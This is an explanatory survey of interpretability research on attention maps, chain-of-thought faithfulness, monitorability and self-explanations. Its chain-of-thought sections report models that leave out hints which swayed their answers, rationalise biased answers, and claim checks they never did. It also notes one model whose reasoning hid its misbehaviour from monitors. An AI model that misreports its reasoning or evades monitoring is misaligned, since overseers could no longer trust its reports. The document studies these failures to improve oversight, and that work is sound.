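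A language model had to find the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One attention head attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the model's answer. Two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging the weights across heads mixes the useful ones with the others.

AT2 gives each head h in each layer l a coefficient θ and scores a piece of text s as

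score(s) = Σ θₗₕ × attentionₗₕ(s)

Suppose one head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "Chargers" 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. "Chargers" has the higher average, at 0.45 compared with 0.35 for "21". But with coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, "21" scores 0.61 and "Chargers" scores 0.18.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran each one 32 times, each time removing tokens at random, half of them on average. They then chose the coefficients so that the scores would predict how these removals changed the probability of the model's original response. This takes about 64,000 runs but only has to be done once per model.

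AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One test removed the five pieces of text that AT2 scored highest and measured how much less likely the response became. Another removed random sets of pieces and checked whether their combined scores predicted the change in likelihood.

AT2 consistently did better than average attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as fitting new scores to each example, which takes dozens of runs each time. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, for which average attention worked poorly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

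AT2 partly counters Bastings and Filippova's view that there is no compelling reason to use attention. Once trained, it took less than half as long as a single run of Llama-3.1-8B and an eighth as long as the backward pass needed to compute a gradient. When the researchers used it to remove irrelevant passages and then asked the model the question again, the answers improved. AT2's speed is a good reason to use attention when checking thousands of long answers.

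The tests favour AT2 over gradients and average attention because they remove text, and AT2 was trained to predict the effects of doing so. AT2 also gives each head the same coefficient for every text, even if the head matters for numbers but not for names. A good average result therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores for a particular answer are right.

### Training models that are easier to explain

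All these methods start with a finished model, but developers can also change the model itself, for example by making attention sparse, so that most weights are exactly zero. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, does this by finding the set of non-negative numbers summing to 1 that is closest to the scores. For the three-word review "the film dragged", with scores of 0, 2 and 1, softmax gave weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Sparsemax gives 0, 1 and 0.

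Sparse attention produces a clearer map, but Meister and colleagues saw no sign that it is a better guide to the input. They had found that each hidden state mixes many words even when attention is sparse. In models of long film reviews, sparser attention correlated less with the importance of the input words, and the number of words that influenced the output did not shrink to match the number of highlighted positions. They suspect that the models respond by spreading information across other hidden states. Their evidence is limited to three classification tasks, though, and they mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did help by a different measure.

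Later work makes attention sparse by penalising the number of connections between positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, which also requires the model to predict as well as an ordinary one. This approach is more promising for transformers because information can move between positions only through attention, so removing connections in every layer should limit how much information from different words mixes.

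*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) demonstrates the idea with four-layer models that add two-digit numbers. An ordinary model and a sparse one both get the sums right, but the ordinary model's attention is scattered. The sparse model first attends to the two digits it has to add, and in the next layer attends to the carried 1 only when there is one. This pattern is a plausible explanation because it matches how people add. Removing the connection to the carried digit would test whether the model uses it.

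According to the survey, one drawback is that an existing language model needs further training to become sparse. The sparse version is then a different model, so its attention maps are good evidence about a deployed system only if the developer deploys that version.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, start instead from what a faithful explanation should be able to predict. They set two conditions:

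- **Agreement:** the explanation's scores predict what an intervention will do to the output, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training has prepared it for that kind of intervention.

Suppose an explanation predicts that removing "waste" will lower the score for "negative" by 1.2, and the actual drop is 1.1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the explanation meets the agreement condition. But if the model has never processed a text with a gap in it, the test fails the validity condition, because the drop could be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

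Their language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to generate text by filling in masked words, so an input with a masked word resembles what it saw in training. To score an input word, they mask it and measure how much the output score changes. Madsen had earlier trained RoBERTa to handle masked words in a similar way, but only after its main training.

Steerling-8B also represents text using thousands of labelled concepts, such as sports or politics, just before its output layer. The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder they don't explain, so changing a concept has exactly the effect its contribution predicts. The concept module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. On benchmarks, the model averages within about 10% of comparable models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

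These guarantees cover only the specified interventions. For example, measuring the effect of masking one word doesn't establish what masking two together would do. A concept labelled "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender, so its contribution would be numerically correct but its label would mislead an auditor. The exact sum starts from the concepts, so it doesn't explain why the layers below activated them. Steerling-8B has attention layers, but none of these explanations requires reading the attention weights.

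### Where a head attends and what it copies

Attention weights have a more natural role in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the algorithm that a trained network uses. They ask what a particular head does, and the weights directly record part of the answer.

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed analysing each head as two separate circuits. Ignoring some rescaling steps, the score that position i gives to position j, and the vector that the head then adds at position i because of j, are

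scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)xⱼᵀ / √dₖ

addedᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼxⱼ(W_V W_O)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions. The first pair of matrices determines where the head attends, and the second pair determines what it copies from there. An attention map shows only the result of the first pair. Two heads could have identical maps while one copies a name into the answer and the other makes that name less likely.

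Induction heads are the best-known example of a pattern that both circuits help to explain. They continue text that has appeared before. Suppose a story mentions "Marta Kovic" and later says "Marta" again, and treat each name as one token. The model can predict "Kovic" in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next one. The vector at "Kovic" now records that "Marta" came before it.
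2. At the second "Marta", the induction head's query matches positions that came just after an earlier "Marta". The head attends to "Kovic" and copies it, which makes "Kovic" more likely as the next word.

The attention map would show only a large weight from the second "Marta" to "Kovic". A head that simply attends to surnames could produce the same map, so the map suggests a hypothesis that still needs testing.

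One test is to change the first name in the story to "Elena". An induction head should then attend less to "Kovic", while a head that attends to surnames should behave much as before. Another test is ablation, which removes a head's output. If the two-step account is right, removing the earlier head should disrupt the induction head's attention and make "Kovic" less likely.

Researchers can also use patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. They could copy the earlier head's output at "Kovic" from the original story into the "Elena" version. If the induction head attends to "Kovic" again, that is good evidence that it was using that output.

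These tests can mislead, as deleting words can, because another head may do the same job or later layers may receive vectors unlike those in training. But an account that correctly predicts the results of several different interventions is much harder to dismiss than an attention map that looks plausible.

Attention maps alone are poor evidence of how a model works, even when the task is simple. Lopardo and colleagues cite work on transformers that learn to match nested brackets, in which one layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while the model remained accurate. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) also found that specialised heads contribute most to the model's performance and that the model doesn't need many of the others, so a striking pattern may come from a head that has little effect on the output.

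Tests that confirm what a head does may not explain why it attended to one position and not another. Anthropic's first circuit diagrams of 2025 held the attention weights fixed, so they could show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Later that year, its researchers split the attention scores into parts. They treated the vector at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that ideally stand for something recognisable, such as "the previous word was Marta". Because the score multiplies the vectors at two positions, it is a sum of terms for pairs of features, one from each position.

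Suppose the score from the second "Marta" to "Kovic" is 5. If the pair of features "this word is Marta" and "the previous word was Marta" contributes 4.2 of that, the head is mainly matching the repeated name. If most of the score comes from a general "surname" feature, the head is doing something simpler. Either explanation could be tested by weakening a feature and checking whether the attention changes.

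The analysis depends on the quality of the features, which another program usually has to learn first. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for this, find different sets of features when training starts from different random values. Each softmax weight also depends on the other scores, so explaining one score doesn't fully explain its weight.

### Which questions can attention weights answer?

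Attention weights are reliable evidence about the attention step itself, because they are the proportions in which a head mixes the value vectors. Someone studying how a model copies names can use them to choose which of several thousand heads to test first. Combined with coefficients learned from interventions, the weights can help a reader find the parts of a long document that a generated answer probably relied on.

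Attention weights are poor evidence that a word caused an output, and even worse evidence that a word played no part. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender should change or remove the gendered words and measure how the output changes, whatever the attention weights are.

Faithfulness matters less for some goals. Bastings and Filippova mention a study by Strout and colleagues in which people completed a task faster with attention trained on human guidance than with random or ordinary attention. Such highlighting can help someone skim documents even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

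## Is a chain of thought a faithful account of the answer?

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. People read this chain of thought as an explanation of the answer, much as they once read attention maps. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the text to a scratchpad. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step.

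A chain of thought is part of the computation, as attention weights are, because the model uses it to compute every later token, including the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes it as another intermediate representation that a model learns because it helps produce the output. The paper warns that a chain of thought can look like a complete account because it is readable.

A chain of thought contains statements that can be false, whereas an attention weight of 0.67 is simply a number the model used. If a model writes "I chose B because copper conducts heat" but chose B only because of a hint in the prompt, its explanation is false. If both influenced the choice, the explanation is true but incomplete. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such text "pre-interpreted", because nobody has to translate vectors into words, but names unfaithfulness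 as its most important limitation.

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually either edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or add something to the prompt meant to sway the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Does the answer change when the reasoning does?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, each about four sentences long. Then they cut each chain off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after all four, the other three probably didn't produce it.

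The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One question stated that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four, then asked what share of the whole population has at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from there to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the answer depended on the written reasoning.

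The last two columns of the table show the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
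| Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder school science | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the easier science questions, the model hardly needed written reasoning, and its answers hardly depended on it. On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the logic exam, the answers depended a good deal on the reasoning, even though it barely improved them.

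Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. They note that such reasoning can still be accurate, just as a student who knows the answer at once may then write down the correct derivation. Reasoning that does change the answer may still leave out another influence on it.

Two further tests checked whether the text might help in other ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having more tokens to compute with. Having another model reword the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the exact phrasing doesn't seem to matter.

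Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. That wording is a little strong, since a model that gets a question right with or without reasoning will score low on this measure whatever it writes. Their addition results fit this simpler explanation, because the answer depended less on the written steps when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Today's models would find most of these questions easy, so we can't infer much from these results about how faithful their reasoning is.

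*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also uses this kind of editing. It corrupts up to five different steps in each chain, deletes everything after the corrupted step, and tracks the model's hidden states at several depths. It aims to find the step that most influences the answer, and to distinguish a real breakdown in the reasoning from a superficial change in the output.

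### Removing a step from the model's memory

Editing the text has a limitation that erasing attention weights doesn't. If a researcher deletes "copper conducts heat" from the reasoning, the fact is still stored in the model's parameters, and the model may use it anyway. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes whether the answer follows from the written text (contextual faithfulness) from whether the text matches what the model uses from its parameters (parametric faithfulness).

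To test the latter, they remove knowledge from the model itself:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers take one sentence of the reasoning and retrain a copy of the model so that the sentence's content words become less likely. They change only part of the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store facts.
3. They ask the copy the same question and have it answer directly, without reasoning. If the answer differs, the step counts as faithful.

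A whole chain counts as faithful if removing any one of its steps changes the answer. The researchers also checked the altered copies for side effects. On average, the copies gave the same answers as before to 94.8% to 99.5% of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general exam fell by at most 0.3 points.

Across four small models and four datasets, between 22% and 71% of the chains passed the unlearning test. On the same questions, between 16% and 65% passed Lanham and colleagues' mistake test. More chains passed the unlearning test than the mistake test in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests which only edit the text may underestimate faithfulness.

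Some of these passes may be accidents. For Llama-3-8B on one dataset, unlearning a step changed 4.3% of the answers to other questions. If unlearning changed answers at random at that rate, at least one step would flip the answer in about 20% of five-step chains, compared with the reported pass rate of 31%. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset, the same calculation gives about 15%, compared with a reported 71%, so accidents can't explain most of that result.

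The test also covers only questions the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. A pass is decent evidence that a sentence states knowledge the model uses when it answers without written reasoning, but it can't show whether the model follows its reasoning on problems it couldn't solve without it. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have two ways to reach the same answer, and removing one leaves the other.

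Tutek and colleagues took a sample of 100 questions and asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those steps. As with highlighted words, the steps that looked important to people were mostly not the ones that affected the answer.

### Does the reasoning mention a planted influence?

The other kind of test introduces a known influence on the model's answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased the worked examples in a prompt, for instance by repeating one answer choice. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave a different explanation and didn't mention the examples. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), these models also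 failed to acknowledge the influence of hints.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives a clear version of the design. A model first answers a question without a hint. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random and add a hint that favours it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. They also used two other hints: a label in the question's metadata and black squares next to the favoured option.

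When three small models switched their answers after being given a hint, their reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time, and nearly always when the hint was metadata or black squares. Two larger models had similar results, although the figure was as low as 65% on one dataset.

A language model labeled each chain according to whether it mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the chains it labeled as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. The two kinds of error roughly cancel, so the overall rates may be about right, but the label on any single chain is unreliable.

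Newer reasoning models seem to do much better. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 models with public parameters and found 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer suggested by a hint. In 11.8% of them, the model didn't mention the hint in either its reasoning or its answer to the user. But someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in more than half of all cases. *Lie to Me* reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and 0.0% of its answers, though these numbers are rough because the paper relied on counting keywords.

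Where models acknowledged a hint also varied with the kind of hint. When models in Young's study followed a professor's opinion, they acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases. When they followed a hint that Young classed as unethical, they acknowledged it only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

A model can mention a bias in its reasoning without being swayed by it, for example by citing a professor's opinion in order to reject it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) planted biases in 1,500 prompts each for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Claude's reasoning acknowledged the bias 75.0% of the time and GPT-4o's 13.0%. But the biases turned a right answer into a wrong one only 18 times for Claude and 19 times for GPT-4o. Most of the acknowledgments therefore came with answers the bias hadn't made wrong, so the gap between the two rates doesn't necessarily show a difference in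 honesty. Among the answers the bias did make wrong, Claude acknowledged it in 10 of 18 and GPT-4o in 4 of 19. Claude's rate is still higher, but the sample is very small.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises the related problem that a model might have given the hinted answer anyway, in which case its reasoning omitted nothing. Zaman and Srivastava largely avoid this because their hint always favours an option the model had not chosen, and they turned off the random sampling that could make a model change its answer by chance. Young's cases may include some wrong answers that the hint didn't cause.

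There is less public evidence for the most capable models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some tests but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety reports. The paper cites an external study of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues as a possible way to compare them.

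### Contradictions on ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so models might behave better in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints. They asked simple factual questions in both directions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. One answer should be yes and the other no.

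Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly that the river is in India and the salt flat in Argentina, so the river is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200. In the published example, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. Either argument looks reasonable alone, but the model changed its standard when the order of the names changed, and it never mentioned that order in its reasoning.

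Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models 4,834 such pairs of questions, ten times for each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The version with more errors was the one where that lean would lead to a wrong answer.

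GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1,024 tokens of reasoning had a rate of 0.04% (two pairs). Claude's rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 tokens, because it invented reasons to answer some questions that it had declined at the lower limit for lack of information.

The researchers call this pattern rationalisation, meaning that the model leans towards an answer and then constructs an argument for it. They concede that the wording of a question could instead affect which facts a model recalls. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs used different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but the same argument. In 18%, the model kept its facts and changed its argument, which a difference in recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly predict a model's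 lean from its internal state before it began to reason. Rationalisation is therefore well supported for some of these pairs and only plausible for the rest.

The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but bias is easy to catch in factual questions because one of the two answers has to be wrong. A bias towards one of two suitable job candidates is harder to detect because neither choice is wrong. The rates also depend on careful wording of the questions, and ran from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous ones.

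The same study used problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that after "careful examination" only n = 1 works. The answer is right, but the text contains no such examination. Arcuschin and colleagues count a step like this as unfaithful if the model doesn't acknowledge the gap in reasoning and a language model classifies the step as clearly illogical in a separate conversation. This evidence is weaker than that from the reversed questions, because a model may reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

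*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a more general method, changing ordinary prompts to learn what a model's response depends on. It found many more cases of unfaithful reasoning, as well as responses that nobody could have predicted from the reasoning even though it stated no false cause.

### Does an omission make the rest false?

Barez and colleagues generalised from such results in a 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, whose title recalls Jain and Wallace's. According to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez's group accepts that chains of thought are useful for communication and for spotting unwanted behaviour, but holds that nobody should rely on them alone. The group wants researchers to use causal methods to check the text against the model's internal workings.

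*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar argument. The editing and hint tests show that a model can reach its answer in a different way from the one it wrote down, and the text alone doesn't show whether it did. People trusted chains of thought because models that write out steps get more answers right and the text looks like reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, and a few sentences can't include all of it. Suppose a model writes, "Copper conducts heat, so the spoon gets hot, and the answer is B." If the professor's opinion also swayed the model, the account is incomplete, but the fact about copper may still have influenced the answer.

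They offer three kinds of evidence. They ran two other tests on the chains that had failed the hint test. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these chains in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested passed Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test. Many chains that omit the hint therefore still contain something the answer depends on.

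Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each answer up to 128 times and estimated how often at least one of several chains would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. Random mentions could produce such a steady rise, though Zaman and Srivastava think they couldn't. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. The curves for metadata and black squares stayed nearly flat in the small models, as they would if the chance were close to zero. The experiment does show that the model can put the hint's influence into words, but in this example someone who reads only one chain would have an 87% chance of missing it.

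Their third argument uses causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into two parts. Let x be the question without the hint and x_h the question with it, let c and c_h be the reasoning that the model wrote in each case, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over the questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint or the reasoning it led to. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.40, so the hint's direct effect is 0.30. Removing the hint but using the reasoning generated with it gives 0.35, so the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning text, is 0.25.

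The indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the hint. It was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. A reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, had a negative indirect effect with metadata, so its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

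The positive results are good evidence that the text affects the answer, but part of the effect may be trivial. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model almost always stated its conclusion in the last steps of its reasoning. Pasting in text that ends with "so the answer is B" would make almost any model more likely to answer B.

The text can be unfaithful even when the indirect effect is large. The professor's opinion could lead the model to write a one-sided argument for B, and that argument could then lead it to answer B. The text would have caused the answer without mentioning that the professor's opinion made the argument one-sided.

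Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint from a chain of thought doesn't make the other sentences false, but how misleading the omission is depends on what is missing. If a hiring model's reasoning discusses only a candidate's experience, and changing the candidate's gender would change the decision, the account is seriously misleading even if every sentence about experience is true.

### Reasoning that has to be written down

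Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argue that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the necessary reasoning must largely appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues' paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommends reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile.

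Each token passes through only a fixed number of layers. This limit makes the scratchpad useful, and the argument rests on it too. A model that can add two numbers within its layers, but not sixteen, has to write down some partial sums to add sixteen. If it plans something that requires a long calculation, parts of that calculation should also appear in the text.

A model can follow a hint, such as a professor's opinion, without any intermediate steps, so hint tests mostly examine reasoning that never needed writing down. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this distinction between tasks that need written reasoning and tasks that don't, since the answers depended most on the reasoning in the algebra problems, where the model did worst without it.

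The argument from necessity is limited because a task can require a model to write out some of its reasoning but not all of it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on difficult medical diagnoses that they couldn't make without writing out their reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. The models had to write down the steps of the diagnosis, but a tendency to favour one disease in women can influence each step without being written down. The argument is therefore much less reassuring about bias than about long plans and calculations.

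An incomplete chain of thought can still be worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is a different standard from faithfulness. A chain of thought meets it if a reader can detect one particular thing, such as an intention to cheat on a test, and this may be possible even when the text omits most of the computation.

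As models improve, they can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that had learned to predict text better in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) could do more without written steps, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

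*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining and calls for all leading developers to publish their own figures. The trend has already reached products. According to the safety documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

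Training may also be able to make a chain of thought more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that encourages a model to include as much information about its output as possible in its chain of thought. The method substantially restored monitorability in models where other training had reduced it, and also improved it in models that had not been degraded. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a study in which training models to mention such influences cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava, who discuss the same study, doubt that the result generalises, because the test cases closely resembled the training cases. A model could also learn to mention planted hints without mentioning other influences any more often.

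### How far does the comparison with attention go?

Nearly every test of a chain of thought has a counterpart in the dispute over attention, but the two tests always differ in some way that affects how to interpret the result.

| Test of attention | Test of a chain of thought | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Make all the weights equal | Remove the reasoning or replace it with dots | Equal weights still pass on a mixture of the whole text, while dots pass on nothing from the reasoning |
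| Erase the largest weights | Cut the reasoning short | Erasing a weight removes a vector from the sum, but a model may work out a missing sentence again |
| Shuffle the weights | Insert a mistake | A mistake has a predictable consequence, so researchers can check whether the answer follows it |
| Search for a very different map with the same output | Reword the reasoning | Rewording keeps the meaning, so an unchanged answer doesn't count against the original text |
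| Plant a token that decides the label | Plant a hint | Training makes the model rely on the token, while a hint may have no effect |
| Remove features and retrain | Unlearn a reasoning step | Retraining builds a new model, while unlearning tries to change one piece of knowledge |
| Compare with human highlights | Ask people to rate the steps | Both measure plausibility, but people can also check whether a step is true |
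| None | Reverse the question | Attention weights assert nothing, so they can't contradict one another |

The argument from alternatives is also weaker for chains of thought. Jain and Wallace saw a problem when a second attention map gave the same output, because both maps appeared to explain one computation. But two different chains of thought come from separate runs, and the model may have solved the problem differently in each.

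The two cases are most alike in how they hide the influence of gender. Pruthi and colleagues' models got information about gender from hidden states that an attention map labels with other words. In the medical study, the patient's sex affected the diagnosis through computation that the text didn't describe. In both cases, changing the input revealed the influence, but inspecting the attention map or the text more closely wouldn't have.

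A reader can find errors in a chain of thought, but not in an attention map. If a step is false or doesn't follow, the reader has reason to distrust the answer, whether or not the step caused it. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore consider chains of thought more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

People and other models can read a chain of thought, so they can reward it during training. Its contents then depend partly on what earned a reward, and a faithfulness result for one model may not hold for the next version, even if the architecture stays the same. Ordinary attention weights mostly avoid this problem because developers rarely train a model to produce attractive attention maps.

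## Can a model explain its own decision when asked?

After a language model rejects a job application, a user can ask it why. Unlike a chain of thought, the reply, called a self-explanation, can't have caused the decision, because the model wrote it afterwards. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two standards. A text has causal faithfulness only if the answer depended on it, which rules out anything the model writes afterwards. It has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes how the model decided, which a self-explanation can still do.

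A model could explain its decision by drawing on some access to its own processing, or by guessing its reasons as an outside observer would. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the difference with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching what you do, which philosophers call privileged access, while other people have to infer it from your behaviour. A guess can also be right. If an applicant for a driving job has no licence, a model with no access to its own workings could still name the likely reason for the rejection, as anyone could. Guesses are more likely to be wrong when the real reason is one that nobody would expect or approve of, which is when an accurate explanation matters most.

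### Does the explanation mention the word that changed the answer?

If adding a word to the input changes the answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea as a test. In one example, a model was given a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and classified it as neither implying nor contradicting "A tall person in a suit". When the researchers changed the second text to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model's answer changed to "contradiction". Its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

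The models were small, and the researchers had trained them on explanations written by people. In the worst case for each dataset, the search found an inserted word that changed the answer but didn't appear in the explanation for 37% of the sentence pairs, 52% of the items where the model had to spot a nonsensical sentence, and 59% of the common-sense questions. These figures don't estimate how many ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because the researchers were searching for failures and a longer search would probably have found more. An inserted word might also affect the answer indirectly, by changing which other words the model relies on. Atanasova and her co-authors suspect that this is rare but didn't test it.

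The test has a loophole, which Siegel and colleagues pointed out. A model could pass every time by repeating the entire input as its explanation. The test also ignores the size of a change. A word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't. They proposed measuring a correlation instead:

faithfulness = corr(M, I)

M is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't, and I is the total variation distance between the model's outputs before and after the insertion. Suppose four inserted words give I values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Explanations that mention only the first two of these words score 0.99, while explanations that mention only the first and last score 0.

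The table gives their results for the largest Llama 2 model, which answered first and then explained.

| Task | Decisive words that the explanation left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Spotting the nonsensical sentence | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The model's score on the common-sense questions was its best under the original test and its worst under the new one. Its explanations for these questions were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most of the inserted words, whether or not they mattered.

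Siegel, Heess and colleagues (*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, 2025) later ran such tests on 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations by every measure. This is compatible with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depended less on their written reasoning, because that finding concerns causal faithfulness. Large models still failed in odd ways. One with 72 billion parameters was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. It assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that this didn't settle whether the man was outdoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model assigned a 93.8% probability to the answer that he was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implied this, although the original description had also included the sweeping.

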